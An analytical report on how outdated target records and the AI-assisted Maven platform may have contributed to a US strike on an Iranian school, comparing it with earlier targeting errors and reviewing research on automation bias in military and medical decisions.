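Rechecking targets takes people, and the Pentagon had assigned them elsewhere. The DIA concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles, and historically gave Iran's navy less attention, according to the New York Times. Former officials told Bloomberg that some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old when the United States needed it in the mid-2010s. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand targets there, using new satellite images and other sources. They needed more than a year to update the most important ones.

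### Seven-year-old pictures and ignored warnings

Old imagery is the most common explanation for the strike. The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using pictures that nobody had updated for seven years. Those pictures would date from about 2019, when the walls, entrances and painted playground were already there, yet NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* says that they did not show the school. Perhaps they were too coarse to show painted lines, or older than the Times's sources believed. Reviewers may also have used them only to confirm where the building stood, not what it was for. If so, a newer picture might not have saved the school unless someone had used it to check the building's purpose.

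The Pentagon's target-development platform showed alerts telling users to verify old information again, according to a CNN report of 7 July that was based on three anonymous sources and is summarised in Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

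An alert of this kind means only that nobody has checked a record lately, not that the building is a school. If a large share of the list carried the same alert, commanders would have had to postpone much of the opening attack to obey every one, and they may have come to regard the alerts as routine. They could still have checked some flagged sites first, such as those next to houses or public roads.

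Analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, left fixed sites until later, and ran out of time. That order makes sense for protecting US forces, since a missile launcher may have moved overnight. Fixed sites changed more slowly, but their records had gone unchecked for longer, and civilians had had years to move in.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the last days of February, just after diplomatic talks collapsed, the administration demanded an overwhelming first attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, officials told Bloomberg. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days, according to the New Indian Express's summary of the same investigation. Hundreds of those targets were added only in the final weeks, according to the Washington Post, which could not establish whether the school was among them.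 US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Staff could prepare so many targets partly because of Maven. In earlier conflicts they needed hours to list proposed targets and match them to an operation's aims, but people involved in the inquiry said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. On 11 March, Cooper said on the record that AI tools had turned work that once took hours or days "into seconds". By then Central Command had hit 5,500 targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after a month.

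A basic check of 1,000 fixed sites would have taken roughly 500 hours if an analyst spent half an hour on each, comparing a recent image with the file and searching for the address online. Fourteen people on twelve-hour shifts could have done it in three days, assuming recent images were available. This check would have fallen far short of the year-long effort on North Korea, but it would have been enough to notice a playground. The deadline made a second look less likely but not impossible.

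The hurry had a military reason. The Revolutionary Guard's navy can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and a first strike loses much of its value if crews and boats have time to disperse. But buildings cannot move, and Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from rushing in combat, especially when a country chooses to start the operation.

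Haste also can't explain why the record was wrong, because the analyst wrote the note almost seven years before the war. The final days matter because they were the last chance to find an error that the intelligence agencies had left in place since at least 2019.

### The reviews before approval

The Pentagon's targeting manual describes target vetting as an "optional process" that the commander may start. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to omit it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it started the formal vetting process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Bloomberg's June report. Three people familiar with vetting told the Washington Post that the older targets may not have been vetted again.

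No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site either. Officials in the inquiry blamed the staff cuts described earlier, which had left Central Command with one such specialist, and a decision not to involve the team in planning. These reviews were never mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials did not claim that a review would certainly have exposed the error. But a specialist whose job was to find out where civilians would be, including children on a Saturday morning, would have had a better chance of catching it than someone checking coordinates.

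The Washington Post could not establish who gave the final approval for this target. According to The New Indian Express, the inquiry found that confidence in the target's military label stayed high at every stage. This probably explains why several reviewers did no better than one would have. If they all took the label from the same database, they were not checking it independently.

### Was AI to blame?

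The first accounts of the strike suggested human error rather than AI. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Officials briefed on the inquiry told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing programs caused the mistake, but the officials thought ordinary human error was more likely. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list already, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades.

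These sources were probably right about the origin of the error, and no later report contradicts them on that point. Albergotti also calls the changes at the site subtle and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. But three new entrances and a painted sports field are not especially subtle. AI could have caught the error if someone had used it to compare old and new images or to search for the school online. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone ordered an image comparison for Minab.

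In September, officials directly involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller account. They said the site went into Maven under its uncorrected label, along with other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies. It isn't clear why the staff expected this.

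Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the customer's data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence points to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contract provides. Palantir's reply about responsibility does not conflict with the officials' account of what staff believed. Maven combines its inputs on one screen, so an officer could easily suppose that something had compared them, even if a single old record was the only evidence of what the building was. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for such inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, which suggests that Maven lacked one like it before.

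The March and September accounts can both be true. People created the false label and left it in place. Maven then helped staff process it alongside hundreds of others, so quickly that anyone had little time to question it. Staff who thought the software was checking the data had less reason to check it themselves. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

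CNN's sources say that the target-development platform warned about old records, while Bloomberg's sources say that staff expected such warnings from Maven. Neither report makes clear whether Maven displayed the platform's alerts. If it did, commanders overrode a correct warning, and it would be wrong to blame their decision on too much trust in a machine. That problem calls for a rule about who may override a warning. If Maven didn't display the alerts, officers working in it could have taken their absence as a sign that the data was sound, a problem that calls for a change to the software.

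None of these investigations describes software choosing the school by itself. Cooper said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The evidence about Claude is even weaker. The Decoder says that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times says that it helps to identify points of interest and does not create targets directly. Neither report connects Claude to the file on the school.

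Lewis also said that, in procurement, militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". If the people familiar with Palantir's contracts are right, the Pentagon bought software to combine its data but remained responsible for making sure the data was correct. It then went to war without having done so for many of its targets.

### The unreleased inquiry

Cooper ordered the investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The general submitted findings in April. A US official told CNN that Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

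Cohen's sources also criticise the Pentagon for not ordering the third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available intelligence on a strike. One source called this omission "damage control" and recalled that a similar DIA study in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The US official said the independent investigation replaced the third stage. Either way, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved, while other commanders kept choosing targets in Iran without the lessons from the strike.

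In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased. A provision in the House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. That period would not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished, and the provision would not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

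### Where someone could have caught the error

The table lists the points at which staff or software could have stopped the strike. The inquiry is unpublished, so most of the reasons given for the failures come from anonymous officials.

| Barrier | What it should have caught | Why it reportedly failed | Was AI involved? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the target record | A school now used the building | Staff reviewed the site several times without correcting the label | None reported; MIDB often relies on manual entry | Anonymous officials; GAO and the targeting manual on MIDB |
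| The analyst's note of 2019 | Changes at the site | The tool had no link to the target database | None reported | Anonymous officials |
| Up-to-date imagery | Walls, entrances and a playground | Staff used pictures about seven years old | AI could have compared images; no report that anyone asked for this | Anonymous officials; public satellite images of the site |
| Alerts to verify old records | Intelligence that nobody had checked for years | Commanders went ahead for "expediency" | Software gave the alerts; unclear whether Maven showed them | Anonymous officials |
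| Target vetting | An inaccurate or outdated description | The formal process is optional, and Central Command may not have started it | Not known | Targeting manual; anonymous officials |
| Maven's recommendations | Stale data, as some staff expected | Palantir says that finding such faults was not its responsibility | Yes | Anonymous officials; Palantir's statement |
| Civilian-harm review | Children and teachers at the site | Planners did not involve the team, which had one member left | None reported | Anonymous officials |
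| Legal review and command approval | A building that the law protects | Reviewers trusted the military label | Indirectly, because Maven helped prepare the target list | Anonymous officials |

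## Which earlier targeting errors had the same causes?

At Minab, a false record passed through several reviews because each reviewer relied on it. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for much the same reason, and no AI was involved. Other errors began differently. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter despite having accurate radar data on their screens. In 2003 Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft that their system had classified as threats. In Kabul in 2021, officers watching live video mistook an aid worker for a bomber. A more current database would probably have prevented the embassy bombing but not the aid worker's death, so the right remedy depends on where the error began.

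### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, explained the error to a House committee that July (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA had its street address, but a bomber crew needs coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer tried to work them out from three maps, dated 1989, 1996 and 1997, none of which marked the headquarters. The officer used a land-navigation technique that the US military teaches for locating distant objects. It gives only an approximate position, and Tenet said that nobody should use it to aim bombs. The building the officer identified, about 300 metres from the headquarters,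 was the embassy.

Staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals, schools and other protected places near the target. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old site, some four miles away, so the search raised no concern. US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. Satellite images showed no flags or other markings.

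The CIA discussed the target at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located it. The file contained no warning that the position was an estimate, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff took it as established. They compared the coordinates with a database, but Tenet called this check circular because it could not reveal the original mistake.

One officer had doubts about the target, which he had learned of by chance. He remembered seeing, years earlier, that the agency's headquarters stood a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He then left for two days of training without passing it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. He called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. Staff there understood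 him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the agency. His concern never reached a senior manager who could have stopped the attack.

Tenet told the committee that the CIA would not use time pressure as an excuse, and there were in fact about three weeks between the officer's estimate and the strike. He put much of the blame on neglect of the databases. For years, the agencies had moved people from routine upkeep to current operations, and staff saw upkeep as unrewarding. The databases were also meant to "catalog targets not non-targets", so embassies got little attention.

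In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, disagreed with Tenet about who was responsible. He said the error was the Defense Department's because it drops the bombs. Senior officers had asked whether the agency they meant to hit was a legitimate target and how to limit the damage, but they did not normally ask how anyone had found the building. Hamre thought they would have questioned the location if the file had described the method. He also concluded that the no-strike list system was inadequate because it depended on databases that nobody kept sufficiently up to date.

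He defended the campaign's overall accuracy. US and allied forces had attacked more than 900 targets, and he knew of only one that staff had mistakenly located in the wrong building while preparing its file. But he also listed 30 cases of unintended damage, and investigators had not yet found the cause of 14 of them, so his count of one was provisional.

China rejected the explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), a Chinese spokesman said that the two buildings looked completely different and that US maps clearly showed the embassy. Tenet had conceded that investigators later found maps with the correct location, although the officer had not used them. This shows carelessness, but not that anyone knew the building was an embassy.

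Eleven months after the strike, the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and punished six others, including a senior officer and four managers. *CIA-Embassy* (Swan, 2000), a Voice of America report, said that a lawyer for one of them called the group scapegoats for a failure of the system. Tenet had similarly testified that no single person or organisation had caused the error.

The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's mapping agency also set up a rapid process for critical database updates. US agencies were to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and in future wars Washington would ask other governments where their buildings were. Hamre suggested that target files should describe how staff had located each target. These measures suited mistakes about embassies, because a government can supply its embassy's address, but nobody was given the job of reporting that a school had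 opened in a former barracks. The broader promise to make database upkeep a higher priority would have covered Minab, but the Defense Intelligence Agency was still struggling to keep that promise 27 years later.

### Iran Air 655 and the USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried AEGIS, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles against them.

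The error started when a sailor queried the airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. His equipment was still aimed at the airfield at Bandar Abbas, so he also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground there. He reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that another sailor looked for the plane in the flight schedule but missed it. The room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was late.

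From then on, several of the crew treated the aircraft as a fighter. The airliner was climbing, but the sailor who passed tracking information to the officers repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship. The officer advising the captain on air defence did not check the altitude on the console in front of him. He later explained that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. Captain Will Rogers, who was also directing the fight with the gunboats, had less than a minute to make the final decision.

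The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the radar data were accurate. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that conflicts with what they expect. US intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff held Iran mainly responsible and found no culpable conduct on the ship. He doubted that the altitude reports were decisive, but General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last of them "may have been pivotal".

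AEGIS supplied an altitude and a transponder code that airliners use but Iranian military aircraft could also use, and the crew had to decide what the aircraft was. The chairman wrote that nobody had ever advertised AEGIS as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. His comments contradict *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, which states that AEGIS identified the aircraft as civilian. Later writers often make a similar claim, describing the crew as people who overruled a machine that was right.

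They may also have read correct data about the wrong aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a reconstruction in which AEGIS automatically changed the airliner's track number, then gave the old number to a US Navy plane that was coming in to land on an aircraft carrier. The system did not alert the crew to the change, and anyone who asked for the old number would have been told that the aircraft was descending. Alternatively, someone may have mistaken the airliner's falling distance from the ship for falling altitude.

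The display made either mistake easier. AEGIS showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings over time, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system, had served on warships in Vietnam. He had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of climb or descent, but his managers didn't add one. After the shootdown, the chairman recommended that the Navy look at showing climb or descent on the ship's large screens. He also wanted crucial information separated more clearly from the rest. Crist suggested a programme to test how crews perform under stress, and ordered a correction to local guidance under which staff labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

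### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, can do much the same as AEGIS, including firing by itself unless a person stops it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Ding counts only 12 Patriot engagements in the war, including these three incidents.

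Here the machine's output was wrong. Patriot had trouble telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones and could mistake an aircraft for a radar-homing missile. In the F/A-18 case, several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft and produced false tracks that looked like ballistic missiles. The British inquiry into the Tornado, which Ding quotes, found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The right to refuse does little to prevent such errors if an officer has one minute and no independent information about the aircraft.

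Some of these faults were already known. Exercises had shown that the identification equipment performed badly, and operational tests had revealed the risk of confusing aircraft with radar-homing missiles. Nobody had dealt with that risk or covered it in the crews' training. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in 2005 and wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why the known weakness had never been robustly fixed. It blamed a series of human and technical failures, including the Army's operating philosophy, the displays and the software, and recommended giving operators more control. The military then upgraded the software and changed the displays.

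Kahn and colleagues at CSET compare how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran AEGIS. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. Training relied on rote drills. The Army also believed Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, and crews learned to react fast and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) likewise attributes the 2003 deaths to both machine error and an organisation that defaulted to automatic settings.

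The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several trained sailors took part in identifying each aircraft, and a 1991 manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. But the same manual told them to assume an aircraft was hostile if it gave no correct reply and time was short. Human control can therefore coexist with an aggressive rule for doubtful cases.

The comparison shows that a military can buy two similar machines and train people to use them in opposite ways. It doesn't show which way is safer, because the two services face different threats and each approach led to at least one deadly error. The Army's approach gave crews less reason to question a bad classification, while the Navy's gave them more to interpret, which the Vincennes crew misinterpreted under fire.

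### How the purchase shaped the error

Ding argues that officials and contractors make many of the important safety decisions well before a system enters service, often by a decade or more. He contrasts this explanation with two older ones, which mostly examine what happens once the system is in use. "Normal accidents" theory treats disasters as unavoidable in systems whose many parts interact quickly and unpredictably. Research on "high reliability organizations" studies groups, such as aircraft-carrier crews, that avoid disasters through experience and a strong safety culture.

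He mainly criticizes the "waterfall" method of buying software. Officials first write down everything the system must do. The contractor then designs, builds and tests it, and its users get to try it only near the end. Suppose targeting staff want a screen to show when someone last checked each target's record. In a waterfall project, they may not notice that the date is missing until the final tests. By then the database and the screen are finished, and a change would delay delivery. The contractor has met every written requirement, so the military accepts the product and adds a warning to the manual.

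According to Ding, AEGIS and Patriot both followed this pattern. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy a specification and got one meeting of a few hours in response. Congressional auditors, who gathered their evidence before the Vincennes shootdown, found that crews in AEGIS tests could predict roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. An Army research team set out to study whether Patriot operators were alert enough. After reviewing 20 years of the system's history, the team warned against putting too much blame on the operators and pointed to early design ideas that had become expensive to correct.

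Official inquiries often do not examine these decisions. Ding notes that the 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Officers from the operational side of the military usually run such inquiries, and he suggests they prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. Later investigations found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering had made operator errors more likely, and crews across the fleet told the Navy they preferred mechanical controls.

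Ding offers the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 as a contrast. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which worked in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overloaded the planning tool, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. Liaison staff told the engineers what users needed, and the engineers tested each change in a separate copy of the software before releasing it.

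This evidence that early contact with users can prevent errors is useful but limited. All four of Ding's main cases are American, and the one success was a single mission in which a software failure would have disrupted flights rather than fired a missile. Ding acknowledges these limits and adds that continuous updates may be unsuitable for the most dangerous systems, such as nuclear command and control. The errors also had other causes. A better display would have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but the ship would still have been in a gunfight beneath an air route.

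The study also complicates the argument between speed and safety, because AEGIS and Patriot were procured slowly and their designers used the extra years badly. Hegseth's wish to give operators early versions and respond to their complaints fits Ding's findings, but his hostility to testing does not, since the Kessel Run engineers tested their changes even in an emergency. Developing software this way also requires the developer to hear from users. A company that supplies a language model to a classified network, and cannot see what officers ask or how the model answers, has even less contact with its users than RCA had.

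*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws the stricter conclusion that the Pentagon should certify AI weapons before it awards a contract. It argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Certification before the contract would have suited the Patriot hardware of 2003, but software that changes every month would need a new check after each important update.

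### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

During the same evacuation, on 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a Kabul courtyard. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans at the airport. US forces had intelligence that another attack was coming and that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla. They followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and mistook the water containers he loaded into it for explosives.

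The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in mid-September after journalists had identified the victims. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented his review in November. He found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. He blamed errors in carrying out the operation, together with poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that fits what one already believes. A child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

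Kabul differs from Belgrade because the information was fresh. The officers had hours of live video and still saw what they expected to see, much as the Vincennes crew had. More images of the same car might have made them more confident, since each ordinary errand could look like another step in a plot. Said therefore recommended that someone on the strike team have the job of challenging the others' interpretation. The civilian-harm plan of August 2022 turned this idea into the red teams described earlier, but the Pentagon later cut most of their staff.

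### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In the cases so far, a person or a conventional program made the original error. The war in Gaza that Israel has fought since October 2023 raised the possibility that a military had used machine learning to select people to kill and had knowingly accepted a certain error rate. The dispute concerns two decision-support systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender covers people Israel suspects of belonging to armed groups.

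In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army had approved its use although a sample check had suggested that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. They also said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

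The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. The two sides clearly disagree about how much checking took place. Their disagreement about what Lavender does may be partly about wording, since a program that combines sources and scores people could be called a database tool or a system that identifies militants.

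*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the early reports of approvals within seconds as "likely incorrect". It argues that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. The paper makes this point in a footnote, relying on a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, and treats the wider controversy as outside its scope. This is a considered judgement by specialists who did not investigate the matter themselves.

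The confidence level commanders require can greatly change the share of wrong names on a target list. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters. A program gives every adult a score, and commanders decide how high a score makes someone a potential target. With a strict threshold, the program lists 1,000 people, of whom 900 are fighters and 100 are not. When commanders lower the threshold to get more targets, the list grows to 3,000 people, of whom 1,500 are fighters and 1,500 are not. The share of wrong names rises from a tenth to a half without any change to the software.

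The lower threshold also leaves analysts less time to check each name. In 100 hours, they can spend six minutes on each of 1,000 names but only two minutes on each of 3,000, so they have the least time per name when the list contains the most errors. The accounts of hurried approvals and of permissive thresholds can therefore both be true, and both would make commanders responsible for the result. Accepting a measured error rate is a policy decision, unlike the mistake in Belgrade, which everyone involved would have corrected if they had noticed it.

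The 10 percent figure comes from anonymous officers, and outsiders can't check how the army drew the sample or what it counted as an error. They also don't know how long reviews usually took, whether different units followed the same practice, or how often commanders moved the threshold. Without the military's own records, nobody can say how many civilians died because Lavender or Gospel was wrong and how many died because commanders accepted civilian deaths in strikes on people they had identified correctly.

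### What AI adds to the older causes

The table compares the four US cases by the opportunity someone had to correct the error. It leaves out Gaza because too much there is in dispute.

| Case | Original error | What could have corrected it | Time available | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Wrong building, with the embassy's old address in the databases | Staff who knew the embassy; a report from 1997 | About three weeks | Stored outdated records |
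| Vincennes, 1988 | Airliner labelled as a fighter | Altitude on the crew's own consoles | About seven minutes | Accurate data, poorly displayed |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Friendly aircraft classified as a threat | A fix for faults already known from tests | About one minute | Produced the wrong classification |
| Kabul, 2021 | Aid worker taken for a bomber | A colleague assigned to challenge the interpretation | About eight hours | None reported |

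Extra time did not by itself prevent errors. The reviewers in the Belgrade case had three weeks and the officers in the Kabul case had most of a day, but neither group used the time to question the original label. The Patriot crew had almost no time, and more would have helped only if they had also had another source of information. In each case an early label, such as "headquarters", "F-14" or "bomber", rested on weak evidence, and people later in the process saw the label without knowing how weak the evidence was. Hamre's suggestion that a target file should state how staff had located the target addressed this problem directly, and it would apply equally well to targets recommended by an AI system.

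AI could have prevented some of these errors. A language model that searched old reports might have found the embassy's new address in the 1997 document. An image recogniser might have detected the child in the courtyard if someone had set it to look for people as well as vehicles. Staff neglect such tasks because they are dull or because attention is elsewhere, but tedium doesn't affect software.

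But AI also lets a military process far more labels of the same quality. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target came across it by accident, in a campaign that attacked about 900 targets over 78 days. US forces hit more than that on the first day of the war with Iran. If people with the right knowledge learn of a target only by chance, they have much less time to do so when the whole list goes from draft to strike within days. A ranked list on a screen also doesn't show how each entry got there unless the buyer has asked for that. And when a system assigns scores, someone has to choose the threshold, and commanders can lower it to produce more targets without new evidence.

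## Do people trust machine advice about targets too much?

Even with a strict threshold for its targeting software, a military can still strike the wrong building if officers believe whatever the software tells them. Experiments so far do not show that soldiers generally do. When West Point cadets identified aircraft with an AI adviser, they followed its wrong advice about half as often as civilians of the same age. In a larger study, Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily on a machine's information than on a human analyst's. However, neither study tested what people do when a machine gives no warning. In the Minab case, officials say, some staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated records.

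### Over-trust, and the opposite mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition, in which people use a machine's cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they accept the machine's answer and stop checking for themselves. The imaginary radar station that has become a clinic can illustrate the two kinds of error this bias causes.

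In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. Suppose the software recommends a station as a target, and the file also holds a recent photograph of ambulances outside the door. The officer sees the photograph but approves the strike anyway because the system ranked the site so highly.

In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine raised no alert. This time the officer never opens the photograph. She assumes the software would have warned her if the record were out of date, although nobody designed it to check.

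Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Suppose the software compares old and new images and warns that a building has changed. The officer has already seen three false alarms over sheds and parked lorries, so she dismisses this one too, and the missile hits a clinic. The commanders who reportedly overrode alerts about old records before the Minab strike may have made a similar mistake, though the reported reason was haste, not distrust.

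Kahn and colleagues treat over-trust and aversion as separate problems, since an officer who no longer trusts a machine too much may still ignore it when it is right.

### What older experiments found

Most of the early evidence comes from aviation and medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed studies with a focus on healthcare. They noted that decision-support software usually improves overall performance, but that researchers often overlook the new errors it introduces.

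Some of those errors were serious. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, describes a study in which software misread electrocardiograms as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. In another study, radiologists misclassified mammograms when a supposed AI program suggested the wrong answer.

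*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that found both kinds of over-trust. Participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on clinically wrong alerts. They made far fewer mistakes when the software correctly flagged an error. Removing the software would therefore have prevented some errors but allowed others.

People may be especially likely to make an omission when the machine indicates that nothing is wrong. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians seem to defer to a machine most when it indicates that a case is normal. It also reports that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All of these conditions could apply to an officer on night watch whose screen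 shows no warnings.

Kahn and colleagues report that a review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is awkward for anyone buying targeting software. A plausible reason for the effect is that people gradually stop looking for mistakes when they find none.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. One tool is wrong about 200 of 1,000 targets, and its wary users catch 90 percent of the errors, so 20 wrong targets reach a commander. A better tool is wrong about only 10 of 1,000, but its users have come to trust it and catch just one error, so nine wrong targets reach a commander. The second tool makes one-twentieth as many errors but only roughly halves the number that get through. It is still the better purchase, but a buyer who assumed that its users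 would also catch 90 percent of the errors would expect only one wrong target to reach a commander instead of nine.

The older research also has gaps. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that few studies had tested the significance of their results against a control condition. Without one, researchers cannot tell how many of the errors people would have made unaided. Lyell and Coiera linked automation bias to mental load and to tasks where advice is hard to verify, but in the prescribing experiment neither harder tasks nor interruptions made any difference.

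### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question using a military task and a much larger sample. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. In China and Russia, the samples covered only city dwellers. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

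Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI. The score combined familiarity (whether people had heard or read about AI), experience (programming, and use of applications they recognised as AI) and knowledge, tested with two quiz questions. Only 25 people answered both questions fully. The researchers expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as the score increased, and it did. After adjustment for other factors, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent among those with the highest scores.

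Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. A person who has never used AI may distrust it. Someone who has used a translation app and a chatbot has mostly seen AI succeed and may assume that it can also identify aircraft, while a person who has built such systems has also seen them fail.

The curve shows how often people relied on the AI, whether or not they were right to. The computer chose at random whether the advice was correct, so many of the changes people made to their answers were improvements. Another result suggests that people with more AI background relied on it more wisely. Among participants who had done badly during practice, some changed a wrong answer to a right one and others did the reverse. Only about half of these changes were improvements among people with the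 least AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

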